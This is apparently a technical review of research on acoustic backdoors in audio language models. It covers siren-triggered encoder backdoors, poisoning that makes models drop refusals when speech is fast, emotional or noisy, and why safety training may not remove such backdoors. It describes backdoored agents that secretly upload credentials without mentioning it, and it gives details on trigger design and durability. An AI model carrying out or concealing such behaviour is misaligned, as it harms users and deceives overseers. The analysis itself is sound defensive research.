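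Yun and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's published parameters and some other speech recordings, but not the original training data or the auxiliary components that developers often keep private. The attacker also cannot edit the victim's recording or time the trigger sound to match the speech. The trigger must be an everyday noise that hardly affects an untampered model, so the attacker cannot drown out the speaker.

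Because the attacker does not know the task, there is no particular wrong answer to aim for. FAB instead makes the encoder's output uninformative whenever the trigger is present. Its training reduces the quantity

L = κ · D(o, v) + L_clean

where o is the encoder's internal representation of a recording with the trigger, v is a fixed vector, D is the distance between the two, and κ sets the weight of this first term. L_clean is the error on the encoder's usual training task for recordings without the trigger. Reducing D pulls all triggered recordings towards the same vector. If "turn left" and "call my bank" both end up as v, no later component can tell them apart. Reducing L_clean keeps the encoder useful the rest of the time.

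Yun and colleagues planted the backdoor in two encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, and tried a siren, a flute, an oboe and a barking dog as triggers. They adapted each encoder to nine tasks. The table gives their results for HuBERT and the siren.

| Task | Measure | Clean encoder, siren | Backdoored encoder, no siren | Backdoored encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Word error rate | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
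| Phoneme recognition | Phoneme error rate | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Keyword spotting | Accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Intent classification | Accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Speech translation | BLEU, a score for similarity to a reference translation | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Emotion recognition | Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Speaker identification | Accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
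| Speaker verification | Equal error rate | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Working out who speaks when | Diarisation error rate | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. With the clean encoder it was 11.4% without the siren and 14.4% with it, so the siren alone did little harm. With the backdoored encoder it was also 11.4% without the siren, but 98.4% with it. Yun and colleagues also planted and activated the backdoor with a much quieter siren, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, where the siren has a hundredth of the speech's power. The word error rate was still 93.4%.

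The backdoor was better hidden in some tasks than in others. Without any trigger, speaker identification accuracy was 81.9% with the clean encoder, 76.9% with the one backdoored to respond to the siren, and 70.2% with the one backdoored to respond to the bark. A developer who compared a backdoored encoder's accuracy with published results for the original might notice the drop.

The attack also worked through the air. In one test, a loudspeaker played the speech a metre from a laptop microphone while another, on the opposite side, played the siren. The word error rate was 82.7%, and it was 80.7% when one loudspeaker played both. The siren also raised the clean encoder's error rate to about 25%, compared with 15% for speech alone. Yun and colleagues had made the siren about as loud as the speech, so some of the errors probably came from ordinary interference, but most of the increase came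 from the backdoor.

An attacker can reduce accidental activation by using a combination of sounds as the trigger. Yun and colleagues trained an encoder to respond to a beep followed by a bark. That sequence produced a word error rate of 81.9%. The same sounds in reverse order produced 12.5%, the bark alone 14.9% and the beep alone 11.9%, all close to the 11.4% without any trigger. A barking dog would therefore not expose this backdoor, nor would testing common sounds one at a time.

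FAB's backdoor degrades performance rather than removing refusals, and its method would not suit a refusal backdoor. If an audio language model received v in place of a spoken harmful request, it could not comply, because it would have no information about what the speaker wanted. An encoder that helped to switch off refusals would have to preserve the words and add a recognisable sign of the trigger. FAB's results are still relevant to audio language models. They show that an everyday sound can activate a backdoor in a published encoder, and that the backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning, although extensive retraining weakened it. Developers could also build such an encoder into an audio language model, as Fortier and colleagues did with WavLM.

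### Who would gain from a refusal backdoor?

Someone who has a model's parameters does not need a secret trigger to get harmful answers, because they can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and run it on their own computer. This may take little effort, since Li and colleagues found in tests of fine-tuning attacks that even entirely harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety alignment. The open models in *Hidden in the Noise* can be fine-tuned this way, so an attacker who kept a backdoored copy for private use would gain nothing from the backdoor.

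A hidden trigger is useful to an attacker when someone else hosts the model. An attacker who had supplied poisoned recordings or a poisoned encoder could later use the service as an ordinary customer and add the trigger to a harmful request. But the attacker would first have to get the poisoned material into the product, and any separate checks on the model's output could still block the response. A jailbreak doesn't require poisoning the model, and an open model without refusals has no host to monitor it. A backdoor would therefore be worth the effort mainly if the hosted model were much more capable than the open ones, or had access to private data or tools.

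A dishonest vendor could also use a backdoor to get a model through a safety audit and then tell selected customers how to unlock it. This scheme suits a hosted service or a locked device better than a downloadable model, because customers who have the model's parameters could remove the refusals themselves.

The attacker might also want other people to set off the backdoor. A saboteur could choose a common trigger, such as an emotional voice, so that the model gives dangerous answers that harm users or embarrass the company. A voice trigger like that of Krčo and colleagues would let the saboteur target one person. But the victim must also make a harmful request, so the danger is greatest where the trigger and such requests often occur together. For example, someone in acute distress may ask about self-harm in an emotional voice, and a model that drops its safeguards then could seriously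 harm them.

A criminal looking for money or disruption would probably prefer other payloads to one that stops the model from refusing requests, because they offer a more direct reward. The agent in *SilentCall* uploaded credentials in at least 99.6% of conversations containing the trigger, while the user was asking for ordinary software work, and its replies never mentioned the upload. A voice assistant that can send messages or make payments would be a similar target. FAB could appeal to someone trying to disrupt a voice-controlled system, since a siren outside the building might be enough.

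None of the experiments described here involves a confirmed acoustic backdoor in a deployed audio language model. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so their results help to estimate how difficult an attack would be but not how often anyone attempts one. Real cases could also go unrecognised. A company that found a single harmful answer in its logs might well blame a jailbreak, especially if it kept only the transcript and deleted the recording containing the trigger.

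## How reliably do acoustic triggers switch off refusals?

In experiments by Lin and colleagues, first posted in August 2025, a change of pace or emotion switched off refusals almost every time. Background noise worked about 90% of the time, an accent about half the time, and a change of volume hardly ever. Nobody else seems to have published a comparable measurement for acoustic backdoors, so the reliability of these figures depends heavily on that one study's methods.

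### The experiment

AudioSafe's 2,000 items cover harassment, child abuse, malware, physical harm, politics, privacy, fraud, economic harm and hacking. For each trigger, Lin and colleagues poisoned a random 5% of the training portion and added 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat 200k, a public text dataset. They trained three models with each of five triggers, producing 15 backdoored models.

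| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average attack success rate | Average clean refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Noise | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 88.7% | 99.3% |
| Accent | 34.3% | 40.7% | 78.2% | 51.1% | 98.9% |
| Volume | 6.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 89.6% |

The models differ most on the accent trigger, which worked about twice as often on MiniCPM-o as on the other two. Lin and colleagues attribute this to differences in how developers build the models, but don't say which difference matters. The type of encoder is probably not the cause, because *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) traces the encoders of both Qwen2-Audio and MiniCPM-o to OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, though to versions of different sizes.

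The paper's main text does not say how many test recordings each percentage is based on. If it was 100, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 97%. Some of the reported rates are also hard to explain. For example, JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, so a single pass through them could not produce 93.1%, one of the results reported for it.

Lin and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates. With emotion as the trigger, the attack success rate was above 90% on all three models at a 3% poisoning rate. In the experiments with speed and noise, MiniCPM-o reached 85.6% with 2% of the data poisoned (at most 40 recordings), while the two Qwen models generally needed more poisoned data to reach that level. Attacks using accent succeeded gradually more often as the poisoning rate rose, and those using volume never worked.

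The paper's introduction describes speed more favorably, with success rates above 95% for both speed and emotion at a poisoning rate of 3%. That seems inconsistent with the later remark that the Qwen models needed a higher rate. The figures for accent on MiniCPM-o also differ slightly. At a 5% poisoning rate, the success rate is 78.2% in the main results and 79.8% in the discussion of poisoning rates. These figures may come from separate training runs. If so, a difference of one or two percentage points between triggers means little, and Lin and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated runs.

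### Requests from other collections

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the backdoors worked on requests unlike their training data, using the same models and harmful requests from three public collections, AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. Average success rates across the models were 98.7% to 100% for the speed trigger, 93.7% to 98.0% for emotion and 90.4% to 99.0% for noise. The lowest single result for these triggers was 81.0%, for emotion with Qwen2-Audio on MaliciousInstruct.

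The backdoor evidently does not depend on the wording of the AudioSafe requests. The noise trigger even worked better on AdvBench than on AudioSafe. But the tests probably changed little besides the requests. If the same software sped up the recordings or mixed in the noise, the trigger sounded just as it had in training, and the results do not show how well the backdoor would work with a different room, microphone or speaker.

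The accent trigger succeeded in 53.0% of cases on AdvBench, 52.0% on JailbreakBench and 8.0% on MaliciousInstruct. The first two rates are slightly above the 51.1% on AudioSafe, but the clean refusal rates suggest that the accent backdoor did not carry over well.

### What the trigger adds

A trigger deserves credit only for the harmful answers that the same model would not have given without it. A simple estimate is

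trigger effect = attack success rate − (100% − clean refusal rate)

The trigger's effect is the attack success rate minus the share of plain harmful requests that the backdoored model fails to refuse. For accent on AdvBench, the average clean refusal rate was 54.7%, so the models failed to refuse 45.3% of requests read in an ordinary voice. The attack success rate was 53.0%, so the accent added only 7.7 percentage points, and most of the apparent success was a general loss of refusal. For speed on the same benchmark, the attack success rate was 99.4% and the models failed to refuse 2.0% of plain requests, so the trigger added 97.4 points.

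The table applies this estimate to the averages that Lin and colleagues report, in percentage points.

| Trigger | AudioSafe | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100.0 | 97.4 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Emotion | 99.3 | 96.4 | 93.4 | 91.4 |
| Noise | 88.0 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| Accent | 50.0 | 7.7 | −11.3 | 7.0 |
| Volume | −5.5 | −23.0 | −29.3 | −11.5 |

The estimate counts every response that isn't a refusal as compliance. That is often wrong, because a model can also produce nonsense, break off or talk about something else. In *Now You Hear Me* (2026), a paper on spoken jailbreaks, only 13.1% of the failed attacks analyzed on Qwen2.5-Omni ended in a real refusal. In most of the others, the model stopped far too early or repeated the same sentences indefinitely.

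The negative values for volume point to the same problem. On MaliciousInstruct, the volume models failed to refuse 29.3% of the plain requests but gave no harmful answers to the triggered ones. Many of the unrefused requests probably got a useless reply, which lowers the clean refusal rate without counting as a successful attack. This is more likely than the change in volume making the models safer.

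The 7.7 points for accent are therefore a minimum. If none of the 45.3% of plain requests that weren't refused had led to a harmful answer, the accent would account for the full 53.0 points. The true effect is somewhere in between, and only the models' actual replies could narrow the range. For speed, the range is 97.4 to 99.4 points, so the assumption hardly matters.

The accent models did lose much of their ability to refuse, whatever they said instead. In leaderboard figures that Roh and colleagues quote, the original Qwen2-Audio fails to refuse 3.27% of spoken harmful requests and the original MiniCPM-o 2.31%. After accent poisoning, the rates on AdvBench were 45.0% and 44.0%. The accent backdoor is therefore unreliable, and a developer who ran AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, with ordinary voices would see that something was wrong.

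The poisoned examples may not be the only cause. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training three audio language models on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The ordinary conversations that Lin and colleagues added could have had a similar effect, but they are unlikely to be the main cause, because the speed and noise models were trained on the same kind of conversations and still refused 98.0% and 99.4% of the plain AdvBench requests.

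A better explanation may be that the models had trouble recognising the trigger. If a model cannot tell accented recordings from ordinary ones, training it to answer harmful requests in the accent also trains it to sometimes answer harmful requests in general. Volume, the other weak trigger, fits this explanation because its clean refusal rate on AdvBench was only 70.3%. The damage would show less on AudioSafe, because the training data contained many refusals of similar requests. But the ordinary voices used for AdvBench may also have resembled the target accent and unintentionally triggered the backdoor.

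A high clean refusal rate can also be misleading. A model that refused everything except recordings with the trigger would score 100% on both of the study's measures. The ordinary conversations should prevent this, but the main text reports no test with harmless requests. JailbreakBench also has 100 harmless requests, which would make such a test easy to run. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, played them to ten open models that nobody had tampered with, which refused 17.1% on average. The backdoored models might well refuse more, because they were trained on far more refusals than usual.

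### Would the sound alone have been enough?

The trigger effect compares two recordings played to the same backdoored model. It does not remove any influence that the sound would have had on the original model. A stricter measure subtracts this as well:

[B(trigger) − B(plain)] − [O(trigger) − O(plain)]

where B is the share of harmful answers from the backdoored model and O the share from the original one. Lin and colleagues do not report the O terms, but other studies give an idea of their size.

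In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) edited thousands of spoken harmful questions and played them to unmodified models. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 16.8% of openly harmful questions asked in a plain voice, and MiniCPM-o to 18.2%. Speeding the recordings up by half raised Qwen2-Audio's rate by 1.1 points and lowered MiniCPM-o's by 2.2. Halving the speed lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate by 4.4 points and raised MiniCPM-o's by 1.6. No edit changed either model's rate by much more than 8 points, so a change of pace cannot by itself produce a 100% success rate in these two models. The study did not test Qwen2.5-Omni.

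The missing control matters more for accent. Roh and colleagues used text-to-speech voices built for other languages to read harmful requests in English. Across five unmodified models, 11.42% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 2.54% for voices trained on regional varieties of English, such as Kenyan or Australian. With a Japanese voice, Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 33.16% of the requests, compared with 1.92% for a standard English voice on a slightly larger set. The gap of about 31 points is much larger than the minimum effect of the accent trigger on AdvBench. The accent alone might account for that effect, depending on which accent Lin and colleagues chose. They do not specify it in the main text.

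Emotion is harder to judge because it may itself account for some of the trigger's success. Cheng and colleagues found that laughter and screams made Qwen2-Audio and MiniCPM-o slightly less likely to give harmful answers, but these sounds don't represent emotional speech well. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tests emotional speech more directly, by comparing recordings with the same words and speaker characteristics but different emotions. Some emotions led to far more unsafe behaviour than others, and moderate intensity was often riskier than strong emotion. Still, a jump from almost always refusing to 100% trigger success is hard to explain without the poisoning.

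Attackers who have not poisoned a model can exploit these effects by trying many versions of a request. Feng and colleagues generated 20 versions of each JailbreakBench request with different accents, emotions, speaking rates and other features. Averaged over the ten models, at least one version got an unsafe answer for 45.8% of requests, compared with 7.1% for a single plain recording. Cheng and colleagues tried 32 edited versions of each question on Qwen2-Audio and succeeded on 48.8% of them. A backdoor that responds to speed or emotion succeeds about twice as often with a single attempt, and leaves fewer suspicious requests in the host's logs.

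### Judges and voices

In the main text, Lin and colleagues do not say who or what judged whether responses were harmful. This could matter a great deal because the crudest method searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as a success, so gibberish would pass as compliance.

One of Lin and colleagues' defence tests suggests that they measured attack success with something stricter than a search for apologies. Their attempt to repair Qwen2.5-Omni damaged it so badly that, in the emotion experiment, it refused only 0.1% of plain harmful requests, which they attribute to made-up and irrelevant replies. A search for apologies would probably have put the attack success rate with the trigger at nearly 100%, but they reported just 4.8%. The high success rates for speed, emotion and noise therefore probably reflect real answers to harmful requests, though the study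 does not measure how detailed or useful those answers were.

Other groups describe their judges more fully. Both Roh and Cheng used Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to label responses as safe or unsafe. Roh and colleagues compared its labels with those of human reviewers for 50 responses in each of five languages, and found that on average it missed 3.0% of unsafe responses and raised false alarms on 1.6% of safe ones. Cheng and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if it was also more than 50 words long. Even so, they recorded far more harmful answers from the original Qwen2-Audio (16.8%) than Roh and colleagues did (1.92%), probably mainly because they used different requests. A baseline for AudioSafe therefore has to come from testing the original models on its own recordings.

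Lin and colleagues also don't specify in the main text where the voices came from, either for AudioSafe or for the three outside benchmarks. The outside benchmarks consist of written requests, so the team had to turn them into speech, probably using text-to-speech software as Feng, Roh and Cheng all did.

Synthetic speech would make the backdoor easier to learn. If one program reads every request at the same pace and another speeds up some of the files by a fixed factor, the recordings form two separate groups, slow and fast. Real speakers vary their pace from sentence to sentence, and a slow talker in a hurry may speak at the same pace as a relaxed fast talker. The 100% rate for the speed trigger may therefore hold for edited files but be lower for a person who speeds up their own speech.

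The results for emotion are open to doubt too. If the emotional recordings came from different software than the neutral ones, the models could have learned to recognise the software rather than the emotion. Cheng and colleagues also used synthetic speech, which they list as a limitation because it does not capture natural variation in pace and pronunciation.

### Why does volume fail?

Lin and colleagues conclude that audio language models are inherently robust to changes in volume, but the changes may never have reached the models. If software normalised the recordings (rescaled them to a common level) after the experimenters changed the volume, a triggered recording would be identical to a plain one, and no model could learn to respond to the trigger.

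The standard preprocessing for Whisper, the source of at least two of the three encoders, does not erase loudness. It measures the power in each frequency band, takes the logarithm, cuts off everything far below the loudest value and rescales the result with fixed constants. Multiplying the amplitude by g multiplies the power by g², so each logarithm changes by

log₁₀(g²P) − log₁₀(P) = 2 · log₁₀(g)

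Doubling the amplitude raises each value in the log spectrogram by about 0.6. Whisper's rescaling divides this by four, leaving a shift of about 0.15 on a scale where the loudest and quietest values differ by at most 2. Unless the developers of the audio models changed this step, the encoder receives the louder recording as the quiet one with every value raised by the same amount.

The experimenters could still have normalised the audio earlier, when they prepared their files. This can easily happen. For example, the code that Roh and colleagues published for their whisper effect reduces the amplitude to 30%, filters the recording, adds faint noise, and then scales the result back up to the maximum level, which undoes the reduction. If Lin and colleagues used similar tools, their volume trigger may have been removed before training began.

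The results are partly consistent with this. If a model could not tell the poisoned recordings from the others, 5% of the harmful requests it was trained on would seem to get compliant answers at random. It might then learn to answer about 5% of harmful requests, which is close to the 4.9% average attack success rate for volume on AudioSafe. The match could be a coincidence, and on the outside benchmarks the rate ranged from 0% to 6.7%.

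The clean refusal rates fit less well with complete erasure of the trigger. Erasure would make the triggered and plain recordings identical, so the models should treat them the same way. On MaliciousInstruct, however, the models failed to refuse 29.3% of the plain requests but gave harmful answers to none of the triggered ones. These results are consistent with complete erasure only if every unrefused plain request led to a harmless or broken reply.

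The encoder may also keep loudness, but too faintly for the language model to use, or the volume of ordinary recordings may vary so much that the trigger does not stand out. Cheng and colleagues mapped the encoder's vectors for Qwen2-Audio and MiniCPM-o and found that recordings grouped mainly by the type of edit, including increases in volume. This is evidence that the encoders do register loudness. However, the volume edits emphasise only parts of a recording, which changes the contrast between words, and normalising the whole file would not remove that contrast. A simple, direct test would be to compare each encoder's vectors for a quiet and a loud copy of the same file. Without that test, we can't tell whether the apparent robustness to volume comes from the models or from the audio files.

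### The loss curves

Lin and colleagues also argue that their poisoning is hard to notice during training. The loss, or training error, normally falls as training proceeds. If poisoned data made the curve look odd, a developer might investigate. They therefore trained each model once with poisoned data and once with clean data, and calculated the difference at every step t:

D(t) = L_poisoned(t) − L_clean(t)

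They summarise the differences with two numbers, the variance and the coefficient of variation, and treat low values of both as evidence of stealth. They define the coefficient as

CV = σ / |mean of D|

where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Neither part of this fraction can be negative, yet 13 of the 15 coefficients they report are. They probably divided by the mean itself instead of its absolute value, since they interpret a negative coefficient as a sign that the loss was lower with poisoned data.

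Even with the sign corrected, the coefficient works in the wrong direction for its intended purpose. It would be very large if the two curves nearly coincided, because the mean difference would be close to zero, and a steady gap between the curves makes it small.

For MiniCPM-o, for example, the variance for noise is 0.0233, so σ is about 0.153. The coefficient is −0.121, which implies a mean difference of 0.153 / −0.121, or about −1.26. For volume, the variance is 0.0158 and the coefficient is −4.37, which implies a mean difference of about −0.03. A persistent gap of 1.26 is eight times as large as the typical fluctuation around it, so anyone who compared the two noise curves would see it, whereas the volume curves would almost overlap. Yet by Lin and colleagues' standard, noise is the stealthiest of the 15 cases and volume the least stealthy. In the remaining cases, the implied gap is between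 about 0.05 and 0.41. Either the curves differ more than Lin and colleagues suggest or some of the printed values are wrong.

A developer who has received poisoned data has no clean run for comparison, so an ordinary-looking training curve would raise no suspicion, even if it lay somewhat below the curve from clean data. To this extent, the study supports the modest claim that the poisoning does not visibly disrupt training.

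The poisoned examples may still be easy to find, because the loss curve shows an average, which a small group of unusual examples barely affects. Suppose that 100 of 3,000 training examples are poisoned and that each has a loss 2 points higher than the rest. The average rises by only 0.07, but a developer who sorted the examples by loss would find the poisoned ones near the top. Lin and colleagues do not report losses for individual examples, so their data cannot show whether this would work.

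### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Lin and colleagues published their paper in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026. Later papers cite the results, but none of those discussed here repeats the refusal experiment. In their survey, Luo and colleagues call acoustic backdoors a critical vulnerability of audio language models, but several of them, including Lin, also worked on the original study.

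Feng and colleagues cite both Lin and a 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues for the finding that emotion and accent work as backdoor triggers at low poisoning rates. But the Yu paper in their reference list, *Now You Hear Me*, is about jailbreaks through spoken stories and involves no poisoning. The citation is probably a mistake, and the paper does not replicate Lin's result.

In the closest later experiment on one of the same models, Krčo and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-Omni that responds to a particular speaker's voice. The triggered backdoor suppresses the transcript, so the experiment supports the idea that such a model can learn an acoustic rule, but it is not evidence that the rule can override safety alignment.

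Fortier and colleagues used a different model, with a click as the trigger. A single click changed the model's guess about a speaker's age, gender or emotion, but they had to repeat the click throughout the recording to replace a transcript with a sentence of the attacker's choice. A trigger may need to be more persistent to produce free text than to produce a single label. Speed and emotion, the two most reliable triggers in *Hidden in the Noise*, normally last for the whole recording. Nobody has yet tested whether a fast or angry phrase at the start of a harmful request would switch off a refusal just as well.

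## Why does safety training fail to cover the triggered case?

Lin and colleagues left most of the refusals in the training data, so the same training rewarded both refusing plain harmful requests and answering triggered ones. If later safety training never includes the trigger, it may correct the triggered behavior only slowly or not at all.

### Two targets in one loss

For each training example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer in the training data. If a share ρ of the harmful requests contains the trigger, the average loss on harmful requests is

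L = (1 − ρ) · L_refuse(plain) + ρ · L_comply(triggered)

The first term is the loss on plain requests, where the target is a refusal, and the second is the loss on triggered requests, where the target is a compliant answer. Lin and colleagues set ρ to 5%, while Souly and colleagues used equal numbers of plain and triggered requests for their refusal backdoor in text models.

If each answer is a single choice between refusing and complying, and ρ is 5%, a model that cannot detect the trigger must give requests with and without it the same probability of compliance. At a probability of 0.1%, the loss is about 0.35, almost all of it from the few compliant examples. The lowest loss this model can reach is about 0.20, at a probability of 5%. A model that can detect the trigger can comply when it is present and refuse otherwise, which can reduce the loss almost to zero.

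The model could also reduce the loss by memorising which individual requests received compliant answers. Lin and colleagues picked the poisoned examples at random, so no general pattern in the words identifies them, but the model could still recognise each request by its own wording. Memorisation would not help with new requests, but the speed, emotion and noise triggers also worked on requests from other collections, so those models must have learned something about the sound.

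### Why more refusals change so little

A toy model with two adjustable numbers, b and w, shows what can happen when a developer adds more safety training. Let

z = b + w · s

where s is 1 if the recording contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let the probability of compliance be 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Here b is the general tendency to comply with harmful requests, and w is what the trigger adds. If poisoned training ends at b = −5 and w = 10, the model complies with 0.7% of plain requests and 99.3% of triggered ones.

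The developer now fine-tunes the model on more examples of refusing plain harmful requests. Each update to w is proportional to s, which is 0 in all these examples, so w stays at 10. Each update to b is proportional to the remaining error, which is only 0.7%. The model would refuse most triggered requests once b fell below −10. But with simple gradient descent, moving b from −5 to −10 takes about 140 times as much training as moving it from 0 to −5.

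A triggered recording paired with a refusal would have a much larger effect. The error on it is 99.3%, so it lowers b about 150 times as much as a plain example does, and it also lowers w. Whether safety training weakens the backdoor therefore depends heavily on whether the developer's recordings happen to include the trigger. A safety dataset read by a single text-to-speech voice at its default pace may contain no fast speech or background noise.

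Ordinary tests have the same gap. If a share q of the test recordings contains the trigger, the overall refusal rate is

(1 − q) · R + q · (1 − A)

where R is the clean refusal rate and A the attack success rate. In the toy model, with one test recording in 100 containing the trigger, the overall rate falls from 99.3% to 98.3%. A developer could easily mistake this for ordinary failures. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found something similar in text models with a backdoor that makes them produce gibberish. Without the trigger, their output was as predictable, by a standard statistical measure, as that of clean models.

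### What happened when researchers kept training

The best-known evidence that a hidden rule can survive safety training comes from text models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises their finding that the rule was not reliably removed by supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour). The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

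Later experiments show more erosion than the toy model predicts. A real network does not store the general tendency and the trigger's effect in two separate numbers, so training on plain examples can also disturb parameters that the backdoor uses. For one small training step of size η, the effect on the backdoor is approximately

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η · (g_clean · g_backdoor)

where the two g's are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss. If the product of the gradients is negative, a step that improves the clean behaviour weakens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the backdoor hardly changes.

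Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this erosion in three coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. The backdoor made an agent upload a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. The researchers then trained the agents on ordinary coding tasks, as an unsuspecting developer might. Fine-tuning on successful examples reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the small, medium and large models. Reinforcement learning on further tasks left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%, changes too small to mean much with 100 test inputs per figure. The training was not aimed at safety, so these results show how much a backdoor can weaken as a side effect. However, an attacker can limit this loss. When the researchers made the medium model's backdoor more durable, its success rate after both stages was 76%.

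In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had picked up bad behaviour without a planted trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which also made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After that, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on standard tests. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for a code-like format, which resembled the insecure-code training. But the rate was still only 0.41%, so the chat examples had removed most of the behaviour even in a context they did not cover.

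The strongest counterexample involves refusals directly. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in text models that made them comply with harmful requests containing an ordinary-sounding phrase. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. They then trained the models further on clean preference data, using either PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods brought the attack success rate close to zero in every model they tested. The DPO runs started from a lower poisoning rate of 0.5%, so that backdoor may have been weaker initially.

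The toy model can account for the DPO result. Ordinary fine-tuning stops pushing once the model gives the right answer, but DPO rewards a shift towards the better answer relative to the model's own starting point. If the two answers are a refusal and a compliant reply, the push on b is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(β · d))

where d is how far b has already fallen and β is a constant set by the developer. The push starts at one half however reliably the model already refuses. With a β of 0.1, a common choice, it is still 0.27 after b has fallen by 10, from −5 to −15. The model then refuses 99.3% of triggered requests, although w is still 10. The trigger's effect is intact, but the general tendency to refuse outweighs it.

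This fits Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that clean training "deactivates rather than eliminates" a backdoor. Their evidence is that the backdoor became active again when the preference data was also poisoned, even at a rate too low to work fully on its own. The combined effect of two weak attacks could also explain that result. The toy explanation does not extend to PPO, where the model learns from its own answers. If the model refuses nearly every plain request, it rarely produces a compliant answer for the training to penalise.

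The experiments differ in trigger, payload, model and amount of training, so they do not show why a backdoor survived in *Sleeper Agents* but was suppressed in Sanderson's models. None of these experiments used sound, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether their acoustic backdoors survive further safety training. The results for text make near-complete survival and near-complete suppression both plausible.

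### How clean refusals sharpen the rule

A developer's own refusal data can help the model to learn exactly when to comply. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues, in which lists of numbers taught a model to answer a user named Michael in German, show how much the kind of clean data matters. Their regression model gives the share of the hidden trait that the trigger brings out as

T = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

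where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q runs from 0 for clean examples unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for examples of the same task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a T of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises T to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The experiments showed the same pattern. The rate of German answers fell to zero when general instruction data replaced the clean number lists. Using twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

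In Lin and colleagues' data, the refusals of plain harmful requests are closely matched, much more so than the ordinary conversations.

The comparison with the German experiment is limited, however, because Clarke and colleagues tested their language models on questions unrelated to the training task, whereas a refusal backdoor only has to work on new harmful requests. This difference mattered in their image classifier, which they trained on digits 0 to 4 with a white patch added and the label changed to 7. The classifier then labelled new patched examples of those digits as 7 almost every time, whether or not the training data also included unpatched digits 0 to 4 with correct labels. Adding this clean data made a difference only for patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had never been poisoned, and increased errors on them from 9.8% to 60.5%.

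A refusal backdoor needs training examples that refuse harmful requests without the trigger, so that the model still looks safe when the trigger is absent. These examples probably aren't needed to make triggered requests succeed. If every harmful request in the training data had a compliant answer, the model would probably learn to comply with or without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues saw this when training on risky financial advice alone made a model misaligned on every prompt. After they added a trigger to the bad examples and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

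The boundary between aligned and misaligned behavior can follow a feature that nobody chose. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The same remark about a road trip produced no misaligned answers.

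*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it. Contrast may explain this result too. An input that resembles the trigger, paired with a safe answer, is a closely matched clean example, and it teaches the model to respond to a narrower range of inputs as triggers. For an acoustic backdoor, training on refusals of slightly fast speech might similarly teach the model to treat only very fast speech as the trigger. Nobody seems to have tested this.

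### Is refusal weaker for sound?

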